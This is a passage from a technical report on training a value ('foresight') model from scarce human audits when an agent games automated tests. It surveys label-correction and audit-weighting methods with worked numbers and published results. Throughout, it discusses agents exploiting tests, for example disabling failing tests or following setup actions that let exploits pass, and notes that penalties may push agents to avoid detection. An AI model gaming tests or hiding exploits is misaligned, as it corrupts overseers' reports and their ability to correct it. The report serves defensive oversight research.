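The method worked well on images. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers kept 5% of the labels as trusted and flipped a growing share of the rest to another class. Averaged over all corruption levels, the method's error was 6.6%, compared with 53.3% without a correction and 39.6% for a classifier that saw only the trusted labels. But the researchers made the chance of a wrong label depend only on the class, which is the kind of error a single matrix can describe.

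A foresight model can't use the second step unchanged, because that step assumes that once the input is known, the true label provides no further information about the noisy one. This is reasonable for a photograph, which usually shows enough to determine its true label. An early step in an episode doesn't determine whether the agent later solves the task, and solving the task is strongly related to passing the tests. Suppose the classifier's only input is whether an episode contains the setup action. Averaging its predictions would wrongly give unsolved episodes a higher pass rate than solved ones, 63% compared with 57%. The true rates are 19% and 96%. Since every audited episode has both a test result and an audited label, the overseer can avoid this problem by counting how often the tests pass for each label.

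### Error-rate correction in reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies both corrections to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The backward correction converts the checker's output into an unbiased estimate of the true reward. The forward correction reweights the terms of the training update so that, on average, the update points in the same direction as it would with true rewards, and it needs only the rate of wrongly rejected answers, *b*.

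It may seem strange that *a* is unnecessary. Give every accepted response the weight *b* and every rejected one the weight *b* − 1. Averaged over random checker errors, a correct response and a wrong response then get

$$\text{correct: }(1-b)\,b+b\,(b-1)=0$$

$$\text{wrong: }a\,b+(1-a)(b-1)=-(1-a-b)$$

Training leaves correct responses alone and makes all wrong ones less likely by the same amount, and *a* only affects how strongly. An exploit that passes every time gets the weight *b*, just like a correct response that passes. The forward correction is also of limited use for a foresight model, which needs more than the direction of improvement because it has to predict the values themselves.

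Cai and colleagues estimate *b* during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected answers because of their format. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a reward model accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. They set aside a fifth of the data, spoiled half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code, and counted the reward model's mistakes. One reward model for math accepted only 2% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school math problems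 from 52.5% to 59.2%. A reward model for code accepted 53% of the wrong programs, and the correction improved the two models trained with it by only 1.5 and 0.1 percentage points.

An error rate measured on planted bugs is a poor estimate of the error rate on exploits. The agent repeats an exploit because it passes the grader, while a planted bug, such as a number changed at random, isn't designed to pass. El Mansouri and colleagues also use one pair of error rates for all problems and leave finer-grained rates to future work.

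Results on more realistic errors are discouraging. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), five training algorithms, including the forward correction, did no better than ordinary GRPO when the reference answers were wrong. Gupta and Joshi add that the forward correction failed there even with the true error rates, because the wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes and so depended on the question. They found no test of either correction against an error the agent can learn to exploit.

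### Why the wrong order survives

In the invented data set, both corrections get the overall success rate exactly right, at 53%. They still rank the setup action first:

| Label | Setup action | Other episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Pass becomes 0.85, fail becomes 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Inverted error rates | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| True label | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Inverting the error rates even widens the gap in favor of the setup action, from 0.28 to 0.36.

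Correcting labels with average rates cannot change which action has the highest value. Suppose the correction replaces every pass with a number *u* and every fail with a smaller number *v*. An action's corrected value is then *v* + (*u* − *v*)*V*<sub>test</sub>, which rises with its pass rate, so the action with the highest pass rate keeps the highest value whatever *u* and *v* are. The correction rescales the values without using any information about which passes are false.

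Something similar happens when people use a language model to compare two other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the problems with correcting both models' scores using the same error rates. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using shared error rates on that subject ranked the weaker model first with high confidence. In simulations where the difference in *J* was large enough, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores.

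Fiedler recommends checking *J* separately for each model before sharing a correction across models, and an overseer can likewise check it separately for each action. In the invented data set, *J* is 0.16 for episodes with the setup action and 0.94 for the others, which is a clear reason not to use one set of rates for both groups.

Separate rates solve the problem for any action the overseer knows about. The agent solved the task in only 50 of the 850 passing episodes with the setup action, so each of those passes counts as 0.06 and the action's value becomes 0.05. But suppose another, unnoticed setup action occurs in 60 of the other 9,000 episodes, 50 of which end in exploits and 10 in honest failure. Those 60 episodes would be corrected with the rates for all 9,000, where a pass counts as 0.98, so the action would get a value of 0.83 even though its true value is zero.

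### The audit-weighted label

A different correction works without anyone knowing where the errors are. For episode *i*, let *f<sub>i</sub>* be the automated label, *Y<sub>i</sub>* the audited label and π<sub>*i*</sub> the audit probability. Let *D<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the overseer audits the episode and 0 if not. The audit-weighted label is

$$\tilde Y_i=f_i+\frac{D_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-f_i)$$

An episode keeps its automated label if nobody audits it or if an audit confirms the label. If an audit contradicts the label, the difference between the audited and automated labels is multiplied by 1/π<sub>*i*</sub> to make up for similar errors in episodes that nobody audited.

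To prove that this label is unbiased, take one finished episode and imagine repeating the random draw that decides whether to audit it. The test result and the verdict that an auditor would reach stay the same. Only *D<sub>i</sub>* varies, and its average is π<sub>*i*</sub>. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde Y_i]=f_i+\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-f_i)=Y_i$$

Each label is right on average, so the mean label over any group of episodes is also right on average, as long as the group is chosen without looking at the audits. This holds even for the group of episodes containing a setup action that nobody has noticed. The proof places no conditions on the tests, so their errors can follow any pattern.

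The correction does require every π<sub>*i*</sub> to be known and above zero, which is why the sampling design matters. The auditors must also return a verdict on every episode drawn. If they skip the hard ones, those episodes have a lower chance of being audited than the records show, so the weights are wrong.

Researchers in several fields have derived this formula. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) applies it to social science, where a language model labels thousands of documents and experts check a random subset. In reinforcement learning, it corresponds to doubly robust estimation. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) estimates how well a new policy would do from data that an old policy collected. A model predicts the reward for each action, and a weighted term corrects the prediction wherever the data include the actual reward. The estimate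 is unbiased if either the predictions or the weights are right. An overseer who sets the audit probabilities knows the correct weights, so the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the idea for scientists with a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. To estimate an average from *n* measured cases and *N* others, they take the mean prediction and subtract its mean error:

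$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

Here *f*(*X̃<sub>i</sub>*) is the prediction for an unmeasured case, and *f*(*X<sub>i</sub>*) − *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the prediction error for a measured one. They note that survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator".

### How noisy the corrected values are

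Suppose the overseer audits each episode in the invented data set with a probability of 5%. An audited exploit then gets the label 1 − 20 = −19, and an audited rejected success gets 20. All other episodes keep their test result. If the auditors see *K* of the 800 exploits that follow the setup action, its estimated value is

$$0.85-\frac{20K}{1000}$$

On average *K* is 40, which gives the true value of 0.05. But *K* has a standard deviation of √(800 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.2, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.12 and is negative about a third of the time.

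Much of this noise comes from variation in how many audited episodes contain the setup action. The overseer expects 50 but might get 43 or 58. The overseer can reduce the noise by averaging the audited differences within the group, as prediction-powered inference does. If 40 of 50 audited episodes with the setup action turn out to be exploits, the average difference is −0.80 and the estimate is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. With 58 such episodes, the sum of the differences would be divided by 58 rather than the expected 50. The standard error falls to √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.06 with no extra audits, but someone has to define the group first.

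For the setup action, using the tests at all makes the estimate worse. The average audited label of the same 50 episodes, with the test results ignored, has a standard error of only 0.03. The tests pass most of these episodes and are usually wrong, so correcting them adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness of prediction-powered inference by giving the automated label an adjustable weight λ:

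$$\tilde Y_i=\lambda f_i+\frac{D_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\lambda f_i)$$

The proof above works for any λ chosen independently of the audited labels. Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 uses only the audits. The best λ is about 0.06 for episodes with the setup action and about 0.9 for the other episodes. Using one λ for the whole data set would not introduce bias, but it would suit neither group well.

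In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods for AI graders. They prove that, in large samples, even plain prediction-powered inference has lower variance than inverting the error rates. For yes-or-no labels, the version with the best λ has the lowest variance possible if the grader's verdict is the only information about the true label. An overseer usually has more information, such as the log of the episode.

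Adding more unaudited episodes helps less than one might hope. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that in general, the variance of an unbiased correction cannot fall below a floor proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of careful labels. They propose accepting some bias in return for less noise. With unlimited automated labels, the best fraction of the correction to apply is

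$$a^{*}=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where *B* is the bias of the automated labels and *S*/*n* is the variance that the full correction would have. (This *a*\* is unrelated to the error rate *a*.) Applied to the values in the invented data set with 5% audited, the formula recommends more than 99% of the correction for the setup action, where the bias is 0.80, but only about 63% for the other episodes, where it is 0.01.

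Frankel and colleagues tune the fraction automatically during training. On language models with up to 3 billion parameters, they report better results than unbiased methods when human labels are scarce. Their labels were preferences and math answers, and no agent was looking for exploits. An overseer should be careful about using a single fraction for all actions, because a rare exploit adds little to the average bias even if it accounts for most of one action's value.

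There is also some evidence that debiased labels can produce good models. *DeDPO* (2026) trained image generators on synthetic preferences with a doubly robust correction, and the generators matched or exceeded models trained entirely on human preferences.

### Labels outside the range from 0 to 1

A label of −19 can't be a probability of success, but it does no harm when it is averaged with the labels of many other episodes, as Choudhury's training method does for each state-action pair. In a long coding task, the exact same state seldom occurs twice, so the model may be trained directly on the −19.

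Whether this matters depends on the loss. With squared error, the expected loss for a predicted value *V* is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde Y_i-V)^2\bigr]=(Y_i-V)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\tilde Y_i)$$

The variance doesn't depend on *V*, so on average the best prediction is the same as with true labels. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, is dangerous because it can fall without limit. For a label of −19 and a predicted probability *p*, it equals 19 ln *p* − 20 ln(1 − *p*), which goes to minus infinity as *p* approaches zero. A large network that can identify this one episode can therefore keep reducing its loss by pushing *p* closer to zero.

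The extreme labels also affect ordinary steps, because all the steps in an episode share its outcome. When the auditors catch an exploit, the step that opened the relevant file also gets a −19. If an ordinary action occurs in 100 episodes and one of them is an audited exploit, the action's estimated value drops by 0.20. These fluctuations average out over enough episodes, but a rare action may not appear in enough of them.

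Clipping each label to the range from 0 to 1 undoes the correction, because an audited exploit then counts as 0 instead of −19. This is the same as overwriting the labels of the audited episodes and leaving the rest unchanged. The setup action's value goes back to 0.81.

Capping the weights is gentler. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) shrinks large weights to reduce the combined error from bias and noise. In the invented data set, a cap of 10 instead of 20 halves both the correction and the standard error. The setup action gets 0.45 and the other episodes 0.58, which is the right order. With a cap of 5, the setup action gets 0.65 and wrongly ranks first again. The order flips at a cap of about 7, but nobody could know that without good estimates of the true values. Clipping the final estimate for an action is much safer than clipping labels or weights, because it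 happens after the averaging. For example, if the estimate for the setup action is −0.07, raising it to zero does no harm.

The best way to avoid extreme labels is to audit suspicious episodes more often. Under the compromise design for 500 audits, the overseer checks 100 of the 850 passes with the setup action, so each audited pass counts 8.5 times instead of 20.

### Predicting the audited label

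The overseer can also train a separate label model on the audited episodes to predict what an auditor would conclude, then use it to label the rest. The label model works on finished episodes, so it can use the later steps, the final code and the test results. None of these are available to the foresight model, which has to judge an action before its consequences are known.

The separate group rates above are a very simple label model. They assign 0.06 to a pass with the setup action, 0.98 to any other pass, and 0.05 to a failure without the setup action. A language model given the whole log might also detect when a fix handles only the inputs in the tests. Its labels stay between 0 and 1 and vary much less than audit-weighted labels.

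However, these labels are only as good as the label model. With 500 random audits, it would have about 45 examples of exploits to learn from, nearly all following the same setup action. It would probably label an unfamiliar kind of exploit as an honest pass. The label model is also a new automated signal, and if the agent's training depends on its labels, the agent may learn to produce outcomes that the model mislabels.

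Image experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues suggest how many trusted labels this approach needs. One method they tested trains a network on the trusted labels and mixes its predictions with the untrusted labels. On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, its average error was 29.7% with 5% trusted labels and 11.8% with 25%. Gold loss correction had average errors of 6.6% and 6.1% with the same amounts. The comparison favored gold loss correction because the label errors depended only on the class, and a label model that starts from a pretrained language model would need fewer examples. Still, a few hundred audits may be too few to trust a label model on its own.

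They are enough if audits also correct the label model. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* be its prediction for episode *i*, and put it in place of the test result:

$$\tilde Y_i=g_i+\frac{D_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-g_i)$$

The same proof of unbiasedness applies, so the result is unbiased even if the label model is wrong. If the label model is mostly right, the corrections are small. A pass with the setup action is first labeled 0.06, and an audit that reveals an exploit changes the label to −1.1 instead of −19.

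Using the group shares as the label model reduces the setup action's standard error from 0.12 to 0.03. The table gives standard errors for 5% random audits. The estimates from each of these methods center on the true values of 0.05 and 0.58.

| Method | Setup action | Other episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-weighted test result | 0.12 | 0.008 |
| Average audited difference in each group | 0.06 | 0.008 |
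| Average audited label in each group, tests ignored | 0.03 | 0.023 |
| Audit-weighted label model | 0.03 | 0.008 |

The label model must not learn from the same audited label that later corrects it. A model that has memorized an audited exploit predicts that episode's audited label of 0, so the correction is also zero, and similar exploits that nobody audited keep whatever labels the model gives them. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) requires the predictions to be independent of the data used for the correction. Using half of the audits for training and half for correction would meet this requirement but waste expensive labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes cross-prediction, which uses every audit for both purposes. The overseer can split the audits into, say, five parts, train five label models on four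 parts each, and check each model's predictions against the part left out of its training. Zrnic and Candès found cross-prediction consistently more powerful than setting data aside, and its results also varied less.

Even this method gives imprecise estimates for rare actions. For the unnoticed setup action that occurs in 60 episodes and leads to 50 exploits, the estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is about 0.5. There is also an 8% chance that none of the 50 exploits is audited, in which case the action keeps a value of about 0.83. Because the overseer trains on a single audit sample, unbiasedness does little to protect against these errors.

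### When the auditors are wrong

All of these methods correct the labels toward the auditors' verdicts, so they are sensitive to the auditors' errors. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* lists this among its limitations. If auditors miss 10% of exploits, the audit-weighted value of the setup action centers on 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.13 instead of 0.05. More audits would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 0.13.

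*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adds another random draw. Two people label each audited case, and a known share of these cases, chosen at random, goes to a further review whose verdict counts as the truth. The same correction can then be applied twice. With a single first auditor, for simplicity, let *G<sub>i</sub>* be that auditor's label and *Y<sub>i</sub>* the reviewed label. Let *W<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the case goes to review, which happens with probability ρ<sub>*i*</sub>. Then

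$$\tilde Y_i=f_i+\frac{D_i}{\pi_i}\left[(G_i-f_i)+\frac{W_i}{\rho_i}\,(Y_i-G_i)\right]$$

Averaging over the draw for review turns the bracket into *Y<sub>i</sub>* − *f<sub>i</sub>*, and the earlier proof covers the rest.

Reviewing audits makes the estimates even noisier. With 5% of episodes audited and one in five audits reviewed, a missed exploit that the review catches counts 100 times. One such case lowers the setup action's estimated value by 0.10. It makes sense to review a larger share of the cases where a mistake would matter most, such as successes that follow a suspicious action. The review removes only the errors that reviewers recognize, so an exploit that both the audit and the review miss still counts as a success.

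### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mainly on how the tests' errors differ between actions. The overseer can check this by computing *a*, *b* and *J* separately for each common action in the audited episodes. If they are similar across actions and the errors appear accidental, the test results already rank the actions correctly. Inverting the error rates then takes little extra work and restores the size of the gaps between values, which matters if the overseer adds the foresight model's prediction to other rewards, as the MONA objective does. If *J* is close to zero, it's better to repair the tests than to correct their results.

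If the errors are tied to a few actions that a program can find in the logs, the overseer should correct each group by the average difference between its audited and automated labels. The tests are worth using in a group only if these differences vary less than the audited labels. For the setup action they vary more, so the average audited label is the better estimate.

On long tasks with many different actions, the safest general choice is a label model with audit-weighted corrections, trained by cross-prediction and fitted with squared error. The minimum audit probability must be high enough that no single episode dominates the fit. It is reasonable to use the label model without the corrections only if the corrected labels are too noisy to train on and fresh random audits have confirmed the model's labels for the actions it rates highest. If a highly rated action has a standard error as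 large as its lead over the alternatives, no correction can determine its rank, and the next audits should go to episodes that contain it.

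## Training the foresight model on scarce audited labels

An auditor judges a whole episode, but a foresight model has to value every step in it. Methods for turning episode judgments into step values differ in how many new outcomes auditors have to check and how much the model learns from earlier predictions. The second difference matters if those predictions came from test results.

### From an episode label to step values

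The simplest method gives every step the label of its episode and trains the model to predict that label from what has happened so far. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi)=\sum_{i,t}\bigl(V_\phi(h_{i,t})-R_i\bigr)^2$$

where *h<sub>i,t</sub>* is the history of episode *i* up to step *t*, *V<sub>φ</sub>* is the model's prediction, and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the final reward. For a foresight model, *R<sub>i</sub>* is the audited or corrected label, and the history ends with the action in question. The best prediction is then the average label of all episodes with that history.

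This method needs no outcomes beyond those of the original episodes. The labels have to be right on average, but they can fall outside 0 to 1. The method's weakness is noise. If 500 audited episodes have 14 steps each, they provide 7,000 training examples but only 500 verdicts. When setting aside test data, the overseer therefore has to keep all the steps of an episode together, and preferably all the episodes of a task. Otherwise the model can match a test step to training steps from the same episode and output the label it memorized.

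To reduce the noise, the overseer can restart the agent after a step, let it finish several times, and average the results. *AgentPRM* includes a comparison with 16 such rollouts per step. At that rate, a 14-step episode would produce 224 new outcomes. If 60% pass the tests, auditing them all at the invented prices would cost almost $19,000.

A rollout from the middle of an audited episode needs its own label because the agent may exploit the tests this time even if it solved the task honestly before. Using the test result as that label would bring back the raw reward, so each rollout needs either an audit or a known chance of one, like any other episode, unless it ends with exactly the same changes to the project as an audited episode. In that case the verdict on whether the code works carries over, but someone still has to read the new log if the criteria forbid certain methods.

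Five hundred audits can cover 500 separate episodes or 16 rollouts from each of 31 steps. Separate episodes are usually the better choice because they cover many more situations. Rollouts are useful when the rank of one action is in doubt. For example, the unnoticed setup action in the invented data set occurs in only 60 episodes, so its value had a standard error of about 0.5. The overseer could restart the agent just after that action in many of those episodes and audit 50 of the new outcomes. This would cost at most $6,000 and reduce the standard error to about 0.07 or less.

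Researchers often simplify rollout results by giving a step the value 1 if any rollout succeeds. The rollout method in the *AgentPRM* comparison did this, and *SCAN* (2025) labels steps the same way. If each of *N* rollouts succeeds independently with probability *V*, the step's expected value becomes

$$1-(1-V)^N$$

A foresight model should learn the share of rollouts that succeed, because the any-success rule turns a few lucky or mislabeled outcomes into a high value. With 16 rollouts and perfect audits, that rule would raise the known setup action's value from 0.05 to 0.56. If the auditors missed 10% of exploits, the value would reach 0.89.

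### Bootstrapping from later predictions

Bootstrapping avoids extra rollouts by using the model's own predictions for later steps as training targets for earlier ones. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the target depends on these predictions. In an episode with *T* steps and a single label *R* at the end, the target for step *t* is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_{t+k}+\lambda^{T-t}R$$

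With λ = 1, every step learns only from the audited label, and with λ = 0, every step except the last learns only from the prediction for the next step. *AgentPRM* uses λ = 0.95. At that value, the label would make up 0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 66% of the target for step 6 of 14 in the billing example, where the agent disabled the failing tests. For the first step of a 100-step episode, it would make up less than 1%.

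Bootstrapping can work well when the labels are sound. In the *AgentPRM* experiments, rollout labels took 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens as bootstrapping and produced weaker models. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares bootstrapping with direct regression on the final outcome. In the ideal case, both kinds of target have the same average, but bootstrapped targets are less noisy. On robot tasks, the bootstrapped model's values were more consistent over time, and it separated successes from failures about as well as the regression model did.

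Venkatraman and colleagues nevertheless advise against low values of λ for language models because they let errors in the value model bias training. They use λ = 1 throughout. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most language model training credits every step with the full final reward, and it is an open question whether deeper bootstrapping would do better.

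Bootstrapping can help an overseer with few audits because the last-step prediction is based on the whole episode, including any edits to the tests. That prediction may therefore be low for an exploit, which lowers the training targets for earlier steps. In unaudited episodes, however, this amounts to using a label model without correcting it. If the last-step prediction is too high for a new kind of exploit, the error spreads to every step leading up to it. It is safer to start with λ = 1 and switch to a lower λ only if the model trained with it rates known setup actions just as low.

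### Gold labels alone or after cheap ones

The overseer could train the foresight model only on audited labels, or on automated labels first and then audited ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared these options on yes-or-no questions about language and common sense. In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model got its cheap labels from a much smaller model. The hypothetical prices were $1 for a careful label and $0.10 for a cheap one.

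| Budget | Best accuracy with cheap labels first, careful labels last | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Training on careful labels alone worked best once the budget could buy enough of them, and larger models needed fewer. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a multiple-choice exam after training on ten examples, probably because it could already answer most of the questions. A foresight model may likewise need few audits to learn what a solved task looks like. Predicting what a particular agent will do after a particular step is harder, because general knowledge doesn't reveal how that agent tends to behave.

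Test results take the overseer no extra work to collect, but if the model trains on them first, any action that the audits barely cover keeps the value it got from the tests. The unnoticed setup action would start at 0.83, and random audits of 5% of episodes would include only about three of its 60, too few to lower that value reliably. A model trained on audits alone would have little data on that action, but its training would not bias it toward overrating the action. If the overseer wants a first stage with many examples, the corrected labels are a better choice than the raw test results.

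Another way to get more from scarce labels is to give the value model information that the agent doesn't have. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this in four experiments, giving the value model either the correct answer or the agent's other attempts and their rewards. The agents learned better in all four, and the largest gain came in sudoku, where the value model was given the solved grid. A foresight model could similarly be given the success criteria that an expert wrote before the audit. If it were given rewards from other attempts, those would have to be audited labels rather than test results.

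Reference answers can also bias the labels. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the steps of math solutions. When the model could see the correct answer, it tended to approve flawed steps that led to the right result and reject sound steps that led to a wrong one. A majority vote of 16 independent checks made without the answer produced slightly better training data.

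### The OpenHands critic

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on users' conversations with OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. They divided the conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to when the agent says the work is finished. They could measure code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the version the project finally merged, for 5,349 segments (4%). They had another outcome label, whether the project merged the change, for 6%.

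To learn from segments without a known outcome, the researchers added 24 behavioral features as auxiliary training targets. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's work, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two describe infrastructure failures. OpenAI's o3 model annotated the features for every segment without seeing whether the code survived. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to predict the features for every segment and the outcome where it was known.

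The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the critic scores a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They also had each critic pick the best of eight attempts at each of the 148 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which some attempts passed the tests and others failed.

| Training of the critic | AUC on real outcomes | Tasks solved when picking from eight attempts |
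|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | 0.45 for survival, 0.48 for merging | 45.6% |
| Merging, no features | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merging, with features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival, no features | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Survival with features, success means all lines survive | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival with features, success means at least half survive | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Survival with features, regression on the exact share | 0.51 | 45.6% |
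| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Critics trained only on benchmark data, where unit tests supply the labels, were no better than chance at predicting real outcomes. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests is a poor predictor of what users keep. That can't be the whole explanation, because a critic trained this way also did worse than random at picking attempts that pass tests. The attempts it was trained on may have been too different from those of the newer agents.

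The features helped much more with choosing attempts than with predicting real outcomes. For survival, AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.69 with the best definition of success and fell close to chance with the other two. For merging, AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The features were only weakly related to real outcomes. An incomplete implementation lowered the chance of passing the benchmark tests by 21 percentage points but made almost no difference on real tasks. The strongest warning sign among real users was a request to remove or undo the work, which lowered the chance of success by 13 points.

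Features showed a more convincing benefit when the researchers changed the model behind the agent. When choosing among four attempts, the survival critic without features did 7.0 points better than random choice with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 8.1 points worse with Claude Opus 4.5. The best critic with features beat random choice by 3.9 and 2.6 points, respectively. A critic trained on few outcome labels may learn the habits of one agent instead of signs of good work, and auxiliary targets seem to make this less likely.

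The failure of regression is a problem here because corrected labels outside the range from 0 to 1 need squared error. Wang and colleagues suggest that picking the best attempt depends more on good ranking than on a close numerical fit. The failure may not carry over to audited labels, because the underlying verdict is yes or no rather than a survival share. The overseer can check by training a second model with cross-entropy on only the audited 0s and 1s, then comparing how the two models rank episodes that neither has seen.

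The critic was also a weak substitute for the outcomes it predicted. The researchers took a coding model that solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified and trained it separately on three equally large sets of segments. It solved 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on the segments the critic scored highest, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived completely.

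Wang and colleagues describe code survival as a noisy training signal, not proof that the code is correct, so it does not count as an audit. Like other delayed results, survival can mislead, since a disabled test could survive for years. The labels are also not a random sample, because they exist only where the researchers could confidently trace a commit to a segment. Audit weighting cannot make them representative because they have no audit probabilities.

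Labels for the auxiliary targets are easier to get from outside the audits. These targets are events that auditors already record, such as edits to the tests, and a program or a language model can mark many of them in the unaudited logs too. This gives the foresight model thousands of examples of what such events look like, so it needs the audited labels only to learn how much the events count in an audit.

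### Selecting automated labels with gold ones

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used careful labels to decide which less careful ones to trust. They started with 40 million pairs of answers, whose existing labels varied in quality, and trained reward models to predict which answer in a pair people prefer.

The first stage ran for eight rounds. People labeled some pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and language models that could run code. Language models labeled other pairs, using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels and kept the version that best matched the human labels. For each pair where it didn't match the human label, they looked for up to eight similar pairs to label next.

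In the second stage, they trained a separate reward model on human labels alone and used it mainly as a filter. An existing label passed if it agreed with this model and also with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. The curated set contained 26 million pairs.

In tests on the first round, human curation raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone raised it by 0.1. Showing the language models similar human-labeled pairs added 0.9 points over plain language model labeling. People who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full protocol with tools improved it by 3.2. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not beat the starting model.

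Discarding the labels that fail the filter can distort a foresight model's estimates. Suppose a perfect gold model removes every episode in the invented data set where its label differs from the test result. This removes all 800 exploits that follow the setup action and leaves 50 solved episodes and 150 failures. The setup action's estimated value is then 0.25, five times its true value. Relabeling the 800 episodes as failures instead gives the correct value of 0.05. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of discarded pairs and put them back, their best model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

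Like a label model, a gold model can miss unfamiliar exploits, so the overseer still needs to randomly audit the labels it accepts. Methods that rely on a model's own confidence are riskier. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes one that combines the original step labels with the model's confidence, which improved detection of correct and incorrect steps by up to 27 percentage points. If the original labels come from gamed tests, the model may be most confident about the exploits that always pass those tests.

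### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Heath used learned models to supply the approval for MONA in Camera Dropbox, the gridworld where the agent can block a camera and collect the same reward twice. One simple classifier predicted the probability that an action would lead to the intended behavior, and another predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

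In the best run, Heath observed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. In the published results with exact approval, the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time and did not hack. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. Heath points out that an agent that can hardly do anything has little opportunity to hack. Longer training could produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. The published figures for the other two methods come from the long runs, so they do not measure how much an agent would hack after such short training with ordinary rewards.

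The two classifiers are still useful to an overseer whose auditors record exploits separately from failures. An ordinary failure would count as 0 and an exploit as −1, so in the invented data set the setup action would get 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75 instead of 0.05, and the other episodes would get 0.57. Li and colleagues' audits also worked best when a detected exploit earned much less than a failure. However, the larger penalty gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid detection.

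### How the raw reward gets back in

Even with audited labels, the test results can still influence the foresight model through other parts of the training process.

**Test results in the input.** An agent's log usually includes the output of its test runs. With 500 random audits of the invented data set, a model could predict 89% of the audited labels by predicting success whenever the tests pass. It would then overrate any exploit that the audits had not covered. A model can also rely on the agent's claims of success. *R2E-Gym* (2025) examined this with a model that picks the best of 26 attempts at a coding task. The chosen attempt was correct for 42.8% of tasks when the model received everything, 41.4% without the agent's written thoughts, and 37.6% when it received only the final code. In one failed attempt, the model's attention was highest on passages in which the agent stated that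 its fix worked.

The overseer can run the same kind of check by retraining the foresight model without test output and comparing the values the two versions assign to known setup actions. A faster check, which needs no retraining, is to edit the log of an audited exploit so that the tests appear to fail, then measure how far the value drops. Some drop is normal because a failing test is legitimate evidence that work is unfinished, but a large drop means that the model relies mostly on the test result. The model's input must also end at the action being valued, before the final score appears.

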